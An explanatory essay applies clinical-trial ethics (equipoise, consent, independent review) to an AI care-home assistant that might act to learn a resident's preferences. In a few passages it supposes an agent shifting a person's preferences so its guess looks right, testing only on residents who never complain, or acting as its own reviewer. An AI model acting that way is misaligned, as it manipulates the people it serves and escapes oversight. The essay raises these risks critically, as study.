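# When an agent may act to learn what people value instead of acting on its best guess

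## The choice between acting on a best guess and acting to learn

An agent acting on another person's behalf, such as a nurse, a guardian or a computer program, has an incomplete picture of what that person values. The agent usually acts on its best guess, which means taking the action with the highest expected value given its current beliefs about those values. Another action may teach it more. An action is exploratory if the agent chooses it at least partly for what it will reveal, when another action looks at least as good for the person now. The person may get a slightly worse meal or piece of advice today, but the agent serves them better afterwards if it learns something useful.

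Makers of AI systems now face this choice in practice. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that its models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as the instructions they receive, and the models have to get that understanding from somewhere. Medical researchers have faced a version of the problem for much longer, because a trial that assigns patients to treatments by chance gives up some control over what each patient gets in order to learn something. They have worked out detailed answers, but it is an open question how far those answers apply to learning what people value.

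### A resident who sleeps through breakfast

Consider a software assistant that draws up the morning schedule in a care home. One resident sleeps past breakfast unless a carer wakes her. She might like to get up and eat with the others, or she might much rather sleep. The assistant thinks she would probably rather sleep, so its best guess is to leave her alone. But a resident who sleeps on gives no sign of which she prefers, and her silence afterwards fits contentment and resignation equally well. An assistant that follows this best guess every day will know no more after a year than it did at the start. A carer's knock would reveal a good deal, since she might get up gladly or pull the blanket over her head. But as far as the assistant can tell, knocking is probably the worse choice for her today.

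If the assistant had thought it was probably better to wake her, it would have faced no dilemma, because waking her would also have taught it something. Acting on a best guess conflicts with learning only when the assistant wouldn't find out if that guess was wrong.

Real care homes often decide this by rota. Smyth, Cain and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep in Residential Aged Care*, searched evidence gathered by Australia's Royal Commission into aged care and found accounts of managers who expected staff to wake residents at five to start washing them. One resident described having set times for meals, waking and sleep, and feeling that they had no choice left. Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad experiences are more likely to write to a royal commission, so the accounts cannot show how common this is. However, Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *The Support of Autonomy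 for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, directly observed the morning care of 55 residents on eight Dutch wards and also found only limited support for residents' choices. Staff took over tasks regardless of what each resident could do.

### Four ways to find out

An assistant can learn about the resident by watching her, by asking her, by offering her a choice that she can undo, or by trying something on her and seeing how she reacts. These methods run roughly from least to most intrusive.

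Watching a resident can disturb them. One resident told the Australian commission that staff looked in at eleven at night and that sleep was impossible afterwards. The larger problem is that behaviour is poor evidence of what a person values when somebody else controls it. In *Everyday life and boredom of people living with dementia*, a study of long-term care, residents reported that the time they got up depended on when staff came to get them out of bed. An assistant that logged those times would learn the staff's schedule rather than when residents prefer to get up.

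Researchers have made a more general difficulty precise in the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a human and a machine share one goal that only the human knows at the start. In the version in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant sees what the human does but never the preference behind it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that how far an action should change the machine's beliefs therefore depends on the person's whole policy, meaning how she would have acted under each goal she might have. The assistant can learn something from a resident lying still only if she would have rung the bell had she wanted breakfast. If she never rings for anything, it learns nothing from her stillness. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that many different sets of preferences fit any stretch of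 behaviour, and that watching people reveals little about their preferences in situations they rarely meet.

Asking avoids much of this, and developers tell their systems to do it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, directs the model to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Care homes can ask too. Some of the homes in the Australian evidence recorded each resident's sleeping habits on arrival. In the dementia study, thirteen residents described their mornings to interviewers, and their accounts matched what observers saw, so a dementia diagnosis alone is no reason not to ask.

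Asking also has problems. If the assistant asks the resident at seven whether she likes to sleep late, it may wake her, but if it asks the evening before, her answer may not hold in the morning. The form of the question matters too. In the experiments in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), people expressed different preferences when they could answer that they were undecided. An assistant that offers only "wake me" and "let me sleep" may record a preference that the resident does not have.

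Offering a choice that can be undone goes a step further, because the assistant sees what the resident does with a real option. A carer might open the curtain a little and leave a covered tray, while the kitchen keeps a plate hot until ten. If the resident goes back to sleep, she has lost very little. But she can choose only among the options somebody thought to offer. Residents at the British and Swiss homes in *Exploring resident experiences of person-centred care at mealtimes in long-term residential care* always had two meals to choose from, but not always two that suited them, and they had mostly had no part in planning the menu.

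Trying something on someone means acting first and seeing how they respond. The carer wakes the resident on certain mornings, brings her to the table, and notes whether she seems glad. The resident has no say until it has happened, so this way of learning needs the most justification. It also needs someone prepared to accept the result. One submission to the Australian commission described a younger man who could not speak and sometimes wanted to sleep in. Staff got him up anyway. He resisted physically, the only way he could, and staff treated this clear answer as a symptom, so he got a reputation for being aggressive.

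### What the assistant may be unsure of

"What she values" can mean several things, and each of the four ways of learning suits some of them better than others. Gabriel distinguishes between a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that AI research often confuses these targets. For the care home, four questions are enough: what the resident wants now, what she would want on reflection, what is good for her, and how to weigh her wishes against other people's. These questions differ most in whether anyone already knows the answer.

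The resident usually knows what she wants now. The assistance game assumes that the human knows the goal from the start and the machine has to learn it. This assumption fits a resident who can say "leave me be", but it fits less well when she is half asleep or undecided. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone values and should not itself be the target. On that view, even a truthful answer at the bedroom door leaves more uncertainty about what she values than it appears to.

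Suppose the resident stays in bed every morning but says in the afternoon that she misses the company at the breakfast table. Nobody knows yet what she would want if she thought it through, because she hasn't done so, but she is still the person best placed to do it. An assistant can predict what she would conclude, but its prediction has no authority of its own. OpenAI takes this position in a passage of its revised Model Spec, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The passage allows a model to raise considerations that could change a user's mind, such as the likely regret over an angry email, but not to treat its own forecast of the user's verdict as the verdict. This restriction matters for exploration because an agent is tempted to think "She would thank me for it later" before it tries something on someone.

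Other people may know more than the resident does about what is good for her. A doctor knows something about how broken sleep affects an old person, and a dietician knows something about the effects of missed meals. Their knowledge is partial, and it concerns older people in general more than this one. Gabriel argues that no one can observe a person's interests directly, but that researchers can collect evidence about them. He also argues that people disagree less about the main ingredients of a good life, which include health, nutrition, social relationships and autonomy, than about what is rational or right. All of these ingredients are at stake in the breakfast question, and they do not all support the same answer. Even so, evidence can reduce uncertainty about what is good for her, and this kind of uncertainty is the most similar to uncertainty about a drug.

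Other people's wishes may conflict with the resident's. The resident's room-mate may want quiet, the kitchen staff want to clear up, and the morning shift wants the washing done early. *Exploring residents' experiences of mealtimes in care homes* reports that individual preferences conflict with the competing interests of other residents and the limits of collective care. An experiment can establish what each person wants and how each arrangement affects them, but not whose wish should give way. For Gabriel, the task here is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, which he distinguishes from discovering the true moral theory. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise treats it as an open question whether an assistant should serve only its user, while insisting on limits to what users can make it do to others. If Gabriel is right, an agent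 can't find the answer by exploring, because nobody has it in advance and people still have to decide it.

### The comparison with a clinical trial

A doctor who gives a patient a new drug and sees her recover doesn't know whether she would have recovered anyway, or done better on something else. Nardini (2014), in *The ethics of clinical trials*, describes the randomized controlled trial as a way to make this comparison. Investigators divide patients into two groups by a procedure nobody can predict. One group gets the new treatment, and the other gets the existing treatment or a placebo, which looks the same but lacks the active ingredient. Often neither the patients nor the doctors know who is in which group. Random assignment stops investigators from steering healthier patients towards the treatment they favour, and a statistical test helps to distinguish a real difference from luck.

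Doctors face a problem like the one in the care home. A doctor owes her patient the best care she can give, and she also has an obligation to find out what works. A patient who enters a trial may get the treatment that turns out worse, just as the resident may get a knock she did not want. The main answer in research ethics is equipoise, uncertainty about which of two options is better, of a kind that permits assigning people to them by chance. London (2020), in *Equipoise*, argues that the idea covers all research with human participants, including research in economics and public health. Some computer scientists accept a similar extension. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) holds that experiments which adjust as results come in remain subject to the usual rules on risk and informed consent. Little published work extends this reasoning from testing interventions to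 learning what someone values. That extension is an inference, and several differences between the two activities could undermine it.

The plainest difference from medicine is that people can often report their preferences, whereas a patient cannot report which drug works. She can say how she feels, but feeling better does not tell her what would have happened on the other drug. When a person can report a preference, trying something on her to learn it looks hard to defend, since asking her would have been easier and more respectful. The comparison with medicine is stronger when people are less able to report the answer, as with a resident who cannot speak or a question about what is good for a person. Preferences also matter in medicine. Nardini points out that a patient will hardly be indifferent between invasive surgery and a course of pills, even when the experts cannot say which works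 better.

Studying a drug also changes its effect little, if at all. Patients' and investigators' expectations can affect how a therapy goes, which is one reason trials use placebos and don't tell people who is getting which treatment. But no placebo can stand in for being woken, and studying a preference may change it in a way that no trial design can prevent. Suppose a carer wakes the resident every day for a month, and by the end she has a friend at the breakfast table and would hate to miss it. The assistant may have discovered that she likes breakfast, or it may have caused her to like it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* sets this problem aside by fixing the sequence of preferences before play begins, so that nothing the assistant does can alter them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* is about such changes. Gabriel, following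 the economist Amartya Sen, warns that people with little hope of better may also come to want less, so a resident's no longer minding the five o'clock wash is weak evidence in favour of it.

This worry applies to more than breakfast. An agent that can shift a preference can make its best guess come true, and the guess will then look accurate in its records. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to see how often the model undermined users' own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions, and reported that the potential for this appears to be increasing.

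Investigators in a drug trial normally know before they start what counts as success, such as survival or relief from pain. An agent that is learning what people value has to learn this too. Suppose the resident gets up, eats well, and is short-tempered until noon. Whether that was a good morning depends on how much she cares about the meal and how much about her mood, which is what the assistant was trying to find out.

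The two cases also differ in who bears the risk and who benefits. Nardini traces the whole ethical problem of trials to the fact that the people who run the risk are not the people who stand to gain. The resident who puts up with an unwelcome knock may herself enjoy better mornings afterward, which makes the knock easier to justify. That holds only while the assistant uses what it learns for her. Once it applies the lesson to every other resident in the building, she is in much the same position as a trial patient. Conversely, a trial across many residents could show that most of them like to be up for breakfast, which would improve the assistant's guess about her without telling it what she wants.

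### Permission, consent, cost and stopping

One of the four remaining practical questions is when, if ever, the assistant may have a carer wake the resident even though it expects her to prefer sleep. In medicine, the answer is equipoise, the requirement that there be genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. But it is unclear whose uncertainty should count here, since the resident may already know what she prefers.

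The resident could consent in advance to a few trial mornings, but she would need to understand that some of them are meant to teach the assistant and may not suit her. If she cannot consent, someone else may have to do so for her. Warning her about the trials could also change the reaction the assistant is trying to observe.

Decision theorists can calculate the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of deciding now. A positive value shows that the information is worth having, but it doesn't settle how much discomfort one person should bear for it, or whether she may be made to bear any for the benefit of the resident next door.

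The last question is when an agent should stop acting to learn. Unlike a trial, an assistant that schedules every morning has no planned end to its testing unless someone sets one. Because people's wishes change over time, it could always find a reason to run another test.

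## The equipoise argument: when treatment may be assigned by chance

Charles Fried, a law professor, brought the word "equipoise" into research ethics in *Medical Experimentation* (1974) to reconcile a doctor's duty to her patient with the demands of a randomized trial. As London recounts, Fried thought a doctor owes each patient complete loyalty, and so must do nothing that would harm the patient's health and everything possible to improve it. A trial's random assignment and fixed protocol can keep her from meeting this duty.

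Fried argued that a doctor may leave the choice to chance only when she is herself uncertain which treatment is better for this patient. She compares the treatments by weighing the possible harms and benefits of each by their probabilities. Suppose two drugs each have a 75% chance of helping, and drug A does more good than drug B when it works. A is then better in expectation, so she must prescribe it. She may randomize only if the two treatments are equal in expectation, leaving her with no single best guess.

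### Why exact balance is the wrong test

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called this exact balance of evidence theoretical equipoise, and argued that it is conceptually odd and ethically irrelevant. Any evidence for one treatment, however slight, upsets it. Researchers usually propose a trial because something makes a new treatment look promising, so the balance is often gone before the first patient enrols. If it isn't, the first results will upset it. Each pair of patients contributes equally to the final statistical result, so an investigator who would feel uneasy about enrolling the last pair should already have felt uneasy after the first.

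Others had looked for ways around this. The physician Thomas Chalmers recommended randomizing from the first patient, before evidence could build up. Freedman replied that doctors often have to work out doses on patients before a controlled trial can start. Another proposal was to let only an independent committee see the interim results. But a doctor has a duty to find out whatever bears on a patient's treatment, and Freedman compared agreeing to stay ignorant to failing to call the laboratory for test results.

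Exact balance also suits only comparisons on a single measure. The evidence on whether A or B shrinks tumours more could in principle balance. But doctors also care about side effects, whether they can relieve them, and how consistently a treatment works. To show that two treatments balance exactly on all of these, someone would need to specify, for example, exactly how many days of nausea are worth enduring for an extra month of life.

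Theoretical equipoise also depends on what a particular doctor notices or feels. The scale of a graph can make two survival curves look different. A doctor may have only a hunch that B is better, and under Fried's rule she would have to act on it. London adds that the rule allows trials that should not be run. If doctors already have strong evidence that A and B are equally good, they may randomize patients until the trial ends, even though they can learn only what they already knew.

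Some writers concluded that doctors should loosen the duty to offer the best treatment. The statistician Paul Meier thought most people would willingly give up a modest expected gain to learn something of value, just as they accept small risks for convenience. This is the simplest argument for exploratory action. Freedman called such proposals counsels of desperation and doubted that they would work, since many patients, especially very ill ones, would not volunteer. Doctors might refuse too. One breast cancer trial had already failed to recruit enough patients, largely because the investigators preferred one of the treatments. Freedman's objection is weaker when the person who gives up the gain also benefits from what is learned, because he was thinking of patients who give something up for strangers.

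### Clinical equipoise

Freedman's solution was to look for uncertainty in the medical profession rather than in the individual doctor. Clinical equipoise exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, and each side recognizes that the other has some evidence. A trial is ethical when the experts have no consensus at the start about the treatments it compares, and the investigators design it so that they can reasonably expect a completed trial to settle the dispute.

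Requiring disagreement among experts rules out trials of quack remedies, because if no expert supports a treatment, there is no dispute to resolve. Freedman's example was Laetrile, a discredited cancer treatment whose supporters had lobbied for a trial. Requiring a decisive design rules out trials that investigators have narrowed so much to get a clean result that doctors couldn't apply it to ordinary patients.

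An investigator can meet both conditions while firmly preferring one of the treatments. Freedman imagined investigators telling an ethics committee that they would want treatment B for their own families, and he thought they could still go ahead with the trial. Society licenses doctors for mastering knowledge that the profession has validated, not for guessing well. Nobody could accuse a doctor of malpractice merely for failing to follow her own hunch when her colleagues did not share it. If her preference is strong, she may have to tell patients about it, and they may then refuse to take part. But it is largely luck that they are seeing her and not an equally competent colleague who prefers A.

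### The doctor who still has a preference

The philosopher Fred Gifford objected that this does not solve the individual doctor's problem. If she believes on reasonable grounds that B is better, her colleagues' disagreement may not change her mind, and her duty is to her own patient. In the trial, that patient has only an even chance of getting B, which she would otherwise have prescribed. Freedman answers that her belief has no professional authority until she can support it with evidence that would convince her colleagues.

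London adds an argument from consequences. Suppose half the experts favour A and the other half favour B. Fried's rule forbids a trial because none of them is undecided, yet patients go on getting A or B according to where they live, what their insurance covers or who is on call. Forbidding the trial leaves nobody better off and keeps everyone from finding out which treatment works. This doesn't answer Gifford completely, because patients whose doctors happen to be right do lose something when treatment is assigned by chance instead, though nobody can yet tell which patients those are.

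Paul Miller and Charles Weijer, who defend clinical equipoise, accept part of Gifford's point. They think the two kinds of equipoise serve different purposes. An ethics committee can use clinical equipoise to decide whether a trial may begin, but it meets before anyone enrolls and knows nothing about particular patients, so the doctor has to make a separate check for each patient. Miller and Weijer set a looser standard for this check than Fried did. A doctor may offer a place in the trial unless she believes that doing so would be medically irresponsible and has evidence that ought to convince her colleagues.

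London is not persuaded by Miller and Weijer's proposal. If the doctor's check demands less than her duty to the patient, it fails to solve the problem they set out to solve, and if it demands as much, Fried's difficulties return. And if each camp of experts thought the other's treatment irresponsible, no doctor could enrol anyone, even though patients would keep receiving both treatments.

Franklin Miller (not Weijer's co-author) and Howard Brody reject the whole approach because, they argue, research is not therapy. A doctor treats patients to help them, while an investigator enrols participants to answer a question, so the duty of care is the wrong standard. They would ask instead whether investigators exploit participants, which depends on the quality of the science, the size of the risks and the participants' consent. Trials do include procedures that no duty of care could justify, such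 as extra tests that carry some risk and serve only the research. Miller and Weijer let committees weigh those risks against the value of the knowledge, but require equipoise for the treatments themselves. Critics including Franklin Miller and Brody find this arbitrary, since they see no clear reason why a committee may weigh a participant's interests against society's when it approves an extra test but not when it approves a treatment. Miller and Weijer reply that sick people have a claim to care.

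London agrees with Miller and Brody that the doctor's duty is the wrong foundation. Economists and psychologists run randomized trials too, and it would be strange if the same protocol had to meet a different standard depending on whether a physician led it. The duty also sets no clear limit on risk. Taken literally, it would stop a doctor from letting a patient donate a kidney, and if it is relaxed to allow the donation, it no longer shows which research risks are too great.

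But London keeps equipoise and bases it on equal respect instead. Research must not undermine any participant's standing as the equal of the other participants and of the people the research is meant to benefit. Investigators may therefore assign someone a treatment only if informed experts disagree, or are uncertain, about whether another available option would be better for that person. Investigators can check this by asking an expert from each camp whether the treatment that camp favours would suit the patient. London argues that the same test can justify adaptive trials, in which the odds of getting each treatment shift as results come in.

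The test protects only what London calls basic interests, meaning the physical and mental capacities and the social freedoms that people need to form, pursue and revise a plan of life. Investigators may ask participants to sacrifice some of their other, personal interests, for instance by putting up with an unpleasant experience, if the research requires it and the participants agree. London would therefore allow a placebo in a trial of a baldness treatment even though effective treatments exist. Participants may also accept some risk to their basic interests for the sake of others, up to about the level society accepts for volunteer firefighters and paramedics.

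This change of foundation matters when equipoise is used outside medicine. A program that schedules mornings in a care home has no physician's duty to its residents, so on Fried's or Freedman's account it is unclear why equipoise should bind it. London instead holds that anyone who exposes people to risk in order to learn something owes them equal respect.

### The hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau

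In 2026 investigators and their critics disagreed over whether a vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau rested on any real uncertainty. The Bandim Health Project, a research centre run by Danish and Guinean scientists, planned to enrol 14,000 newborns. According to the project's *Hepatitis B vaccine at birth*, half of them, chosen by chance, would get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. The others would get their first dose at six weeks, in line with national policy. All the children would get the usual newborn vaccines against tuberculosis and polio, and hepatitis B doses at 6, 10 and 14 weeks.

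The investigators accepted that the birth dose prevents hepatitis B. They wanted to know whether it has other effects on children's health, good or bad, so they planned to compare deaths and hospital admissions in the two groups. Two observational studies, from The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau, had raised the question of whether the vaccine affects overall mortality differently in boys and girls.

The World Health Organization objected in February in its *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau*. WHO pointed out that the birth dose prevents 70–95% of transmission from mother to child, and that about 90% of babies infected during birth become chronic carriers, with a high risk of cirrhosis and liver cancer. Withholding the dose would expose babies to foreseeable harm. WHO accepts an untreated comparison group only if no proven intervention exists or if the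 design is indispensable for answering a critical question, and it thought neither condition was met. It saw too little credible evidence of danger from the vaccine to justify the risk of withholding it.

WHO also criticized the design because a trial without a placebo was open to bias and might not produce results useful for policy. It argued that a country's lack of resources cannot excuse researchers for withholding proven care. At the least, the researchers could have tested pregnant women and vaccinated the babies who were exposed. WHO estimates that more than 12% of adults in Guinea-Bissau have chronic hepatitis B. If the rate among mothers is similar, over 800 of the 7,000 babies in the group without the birth dose would have been born to infected mothers.

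Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026) answered that no child would lose anything. Guinea-Bissau was not giving newborns the vaccine and did not plan to start until 2028. The trial would give thousands of babies a dose they would otherwise miss, so fewer would be exposed to infection than without it. Once the country adopted the new policy, investigators could no longer compare it with the old one. They had considered testing mothers but worried about identifying infected women who had no guarantee of treatment.

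The investigators also appealed directly to clinical equipoise. In the Bandim Health Project's *Ethical questions about the planned hepatitis B birth dose trial in Guinea-Bissau*, they observed that some people accused them of depriving children of a vital vaccine, and others of exposing children to a harmful one. The accusations can't both be true, and the investigators took this as a sign of how little good evidence there was. This argument is weak because clinical equipoise requires disagreement among experts who know the evidence, and a public dispute between two sets of critics doesn't establish that.

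Their argument about overall health is better. Freedman stressed that doctors choose between treatments on a combination of effects, so proof that a vaccine prevents one disease doesn't fully settle whether children do better with it. But almost every proven treatment has some possible effect that nobody has tested in a randomized trial. If an untested possibility were enough for equipoise, investigators could withhold nearly any proven treatment. Equipoise requires enough evidence of harm that at least some informed experts would advise against the treatment, and WHO complained that the investigators had not shown this.

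London's test has to hold for each child separately, and whether the mother is infected makes a large difference. Few experts, if any, would advise waiting six weeks to vaccinate the baby of an infected mother. Waiting is more open to debate when the mother is not infected, and the investigators noted that some places test mothers and vaccinate only the exposed newborns. The original design did not test mothers, so it could not separate these two groups of babies. The Bandim Health Project's revised *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) added a placebo and tests for mothers, which partly met WHO's objections.

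The revised trial won approval from the national ethics committee in July and from the University of Southern Denmark in October, but it never began. Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026) reports that the health minister said in October that a government ban from January still stood. The cancellation is weak evidence about whether the revised design was ethical, because the dispute was by then about much more than equipoise. Critics asked whether researchers expected African families to take risks that they would not accept in richer countries. CIDRAP's *Danish university places hold on controversial hepatitis B vaccine study in Guinea-Bissau* reports that the university's dean raised possible conflicts of interest in the original local approval.

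The investigators also compared the trial with the care the babies would have got without it, while WHO compared it with the best proven care. London accepts that local resources matter to some extent. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, for example, no one could have expected a treatment programme in West Africa to match an American intensive care unit. But a dose of vaccine is much easier to provide, and the government had already decided to introduce the vaccine.

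### Whose uncertainty counts when the question is what someone values

Applying these tests to the care-home assistant is an inference. The hardest part is deciding whether the uncertainty that counts should be the assistant's, the resident's, or that of the informed people around the resident.

Relying on the assistant's own credence repeats Fried's mistake. Suppose that waking the resident when she would rather sleep is three times as bad for her as letting her miss a breakfast she would have wanted. The two options then have equal expected value only if the assistant thinks there is exactly a 25% chance that she would rather sleep. At 26% it must let her sleep, and at 24% it must have someone wake her. Even at 25%, waking her is no worse for her in expectation than letting her sleep, so this rule never permits the sacrifice that exploration usually involves.

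The assistant may also be uncertain only because it doesn't know what others already do. On the day the home installs it, the assistant may have no idea what the resident likes, while she and the night carer both know. Freedman's remark about calling the laboratory applies here, so the assistant should ask them before it experiments.

Disagreement among informed observers is a better standard, because it doesn't depend on one agent's hunches. Suppose the resident's daughter says her mother always loved company at breakfast, and the night carer says the resident needs her sleep. Freedman would recognize this as an honest disagreement, since each has some evidence. But experts disagree about a drug because nobody knows the answer, whereas the daughter and the carer may disagree only because neither has asked the resident. If she knows she wants to sleep, their disagreement doesn't justify waking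 her.

The standard also fails when observers agree but are wrong. In the Australian evidence, the staff who got the young man out of bed apparently all took his resistance for a symptom. Under clinical equipoise, a consensus rules out a trial, so nobody could have let him sleep in for a few days to see what happened. Freedman could trust a professional consensus because doctors have training and argue from published evidence, but no such evidence exists on whether one particular man likes to sleep late.

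A third possibility is to rely on the person's own indifference. Freedman reports an argument by the philosopher Arthur Schafer that the choice of treatment belongs to the patient, so a patient's values can restore equipoise even when the doctor has a preference. The bioethicist Robert Veatch also proposed replacing the experts' equipoise with the participant's indifference, so that someone may enter a trial if, given what she values, she doesn't mind which treatment she gets.

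Freedman replied to Schafer that it is bad medicine to offer a treatment the doctor judges inferior, even to a patient who would accept it. He also thought the idea would help only with treatments whose different side effects doctors already know, since nobody can learn from a patient's values whether a drug works. These objections are much weaker when the question is what the resident wants. If she does not mind whether she sleeps or eats, nobody else can say that either is worse by her own standards. The objections are strong again when the question is what is good for her, because a resident may not mind missing breakfast even while she is losing weight.

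Indifference is also a weak standard for learning what someone wants, because if the resident doesn't mind and can say so, knocking on her door would teach the assistant nothing more about her wishes. London made the same objection to Fried's rule, that it allows trials mainly where there is little to learn. The resident's saying she doesn't mind may not show what she wants either, since people who expect nothing better often stop minding what they get. And a resident who can't communicate has no way to report indifference.

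A person can be undecided without being indifferent. A new resident who has never eaten with the others may not know whether she would enjoy it, and she may turn out to care a great deal. Even she, the person best placed to know, does not know yet, and a trial morning could teach both her and the assistant. If she agrees to try it, this is probably the clearest case for exploration, and justifying it doesn't require her to be indifferent or anyone else to disagree.

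So the right standard depends on what the assistant is trying to learn. If it wants to know what she wants now, her answer should come first, and disagreement among other people is mainly a reason to ask her. If she can't answer, those who know her best have to judge, but her reaction on the day should be able to overturn their consensus. For questions about her health, London's test applies fairly well, so the assistant should not arrange anything that every informed person would think worse for her. Freedman's demand for a decisive design also applies. If the home will serve breakfast only from eight to half past eight, regardless of her preference, there is no point in waking her to find out what she prefers.

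Equipoise may matter less for learning preferences than the comparison with medicine suggests. One unwelcome knock mostly affects what London calls personal interests. London lets investigators ask people to sacrifice these interests even without disagreement among experts, provided that the research requires it and the people consent. Weeks of broken sleep would be different, because they could damage a resident's health and her ability to run her own life. But London allows sacrifices of personal interests for research that helps institutions protect people's basic interests. A program meant to improve one resident's mornings has a more modest purpose, so the knock would have to be justified mainly by what she stands to gain and by her agreement.

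The dispute in Guinea-Bissau over what to compare a trial with could also arise in a care home. Suppose a home wakes everyone at five, and the assistant proposes to let a randomly chosen half of the residents sleep until they wake, to see whether they are happier. The assistant could argue that nobody would be worse off than under the present routine. But if the residents have already said that they want to sleep, there is no uncertainty left to justify drawing lots, and the home should let them all sleep. If it has too few staff on the later shift to do that, a lottery might be a fair way to decide who sleeps in, but it would be justified by scarcity rather than equipoise.

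## Consent and the other duties owed to people who are experimented on

Even when equipoise permits a trial, investigators normally may enrol only people who have agreed to take part. American judges laid down this principle in the Nuremberg Code of 1947, part of their judgment against Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Some earlier researchers had asked people to sign forms, but Nardini notes that most did so to make sure participants would comply. Consent now counts only if the person is competent to decide, has adequate information and agrees voluntarily.

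### What valid consent requires

Consent has two purposes, according to *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000). It gives people control over whether they enter a study, and it helps ensure that they enter only if the study fits their values, interests and preferences. Participants must therefore understand the facts and how they bear on their own situation, so investigators have to do more than recite them.

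The Common Rule, the main set of US regulations on research on people, covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. The current text, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, requires investigators to tell people that they are being asked to join research, what it is for, how long it will last and what will happen to them. Investigators must also describe the foreseeable risks and discomforts, the likely benefits to the participant or to others, any alternatives that might suit the person better, and how far records will be kept confidential. They must provide the information a reasonable person would want to know, with the most important points first, in language the person understands.

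Investigators must also tell participants that they can refuse, or leave at any time, without being penalized or losing any benefit they would otherwise have had. Investigators should tell participants about new findings that might change their minds about staying.

The Common Rule would not cover most of what the care-home assistant does, because it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and finding out when one resident likes to get up contributes no such knowledge. Applying the rule's standards to the assistant is therefore an ethical inference. But both purposes that Emanuel and colleagues give for consent apply when the assistant knocks on the resident's door, whether or not anyone publishes the result.

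### Why consent is not enough

Emanuel and colleagues argue that consent alone does not make a study ethical, and they list seven requirements. A study must have social or scientific value, use valid methods, select participants fairly and offer a favourable balance of benefits to risks. Investigators must also submit it to independent review, obtain informed consent and continue to respect participants by protecting their privacy and monitoring their welfare.

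One of their examples is a group of trials of new drugs for nausea caused by chemotherapy. Investigators gave some patients a placebo, although doctors already had drugs that worked fairly well. Nobody needed to know whether the new drugs were better than no treatment, because no doctor was leaving such patients untreated. Patients who agreed to take part still risked severe nausea for an answer of little use. Likewise, a resident's agreement to trial mornings wouldn't excuse a badly planned test. If the assistant changes the menu on the same mornings as the waking time, it won't know which change she reacted to.

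Investigators must also reduce the risks before asking anyone to accept them, where possible by using procedures that people are already undergoing. If a carer already brings the resident a tablet at eight, the assistant can learn from that visit without an extra knock on the door.

Fair selection means choosing participants for scientific reasons, but researchers have sometimes chosen people because they were convenient or could not easily protect themselves. An assistant could do the same without anyone intending it. If it counts complaints against a test, it will learn to run its tests on the residents who never complain.

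Independent review guards against investigators' interest in finishing quickly and advancing their careers. The US federal regulations in the eCFR require a review board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review research in which they have a conflicting interest. An assistant that decides for itself whether a knock was worthwhile is both investigator and reviewer. Nobody could review every knock, but a few residents, relatives and an outside nurse could approve in advance what kinds of tests the assistant may run and how often.

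### The therapeutic misconception

In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues reported interviews with psychiatric patients in trials. Many believed that the investigators had chosen their medication to suit their needs. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, recall that participants could explain randomization and placebos in theory. But when an interviewer asked one of them how they would receive treatment, the participant answered, "I hope it isn't by chance".

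Appelbaum's group coined the term "therapeutic misconception". Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, define it as a failure to understand that the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge, whether or not participants also benefit. They want participants to understand that some procedures serve only the research, that a protocol restricts how doctors may adjust treatment, and that the doctor is also an investigator. A participant can understand all of this and still overestimate the drug's benefit, so Henderson and colleagues treat that as a separate mistake.

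The misconception persists after ordinary consent procedures. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, a survey of men invited to a prostate cancer trial, found that over 80% knew the trial's aims, understood randomization and knew they could decline. But fewer than 40% answered correctly when asked whether the treatments were standard or proven to be the best, and only 12% answered correctly about added risks. In *Caregiver decision-making on pediatric research participation in congenital heart disease*, one caregiver in western China thought "random assignment" meant that the head of the department would put the child in the group with the best resources. Doctors can be confused too, and Henderson and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of oncologists thought the main purpose of research was to give participants state-of-the-art therapy.

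A better explanation helps somewhat. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) asked 154 patients to consider joining a hypothetical trial. All of them saw a standard consent presentation, but about half first watched a 12-minute slideshow on why trials randomize, conceal treatments and limit doses. On a scale from 10 to 50, misconception scores averaged about 25 among patients who saw the slideshow and 31 among the rest, a difference equal to correcting two or three answers out of ten. About 52% of the slideshow group were willing to join, compared with 56% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real drop, and no one was deciding about an actual trial.

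A user may make a similar mistake about an assistant, though this is again an inference, by believing that everything it does is its best guess about what is good for her now. That belief is false if the assistant explores. The mistake is less serious than in medicine if the user will benefit from what the assistant learns, but it can also mislead her about herself. For example, a resident who hears a knock may suppose that the doctor wants her up and start getting up every day for that reason, and the assistant would then mistake her obedience for a preference.

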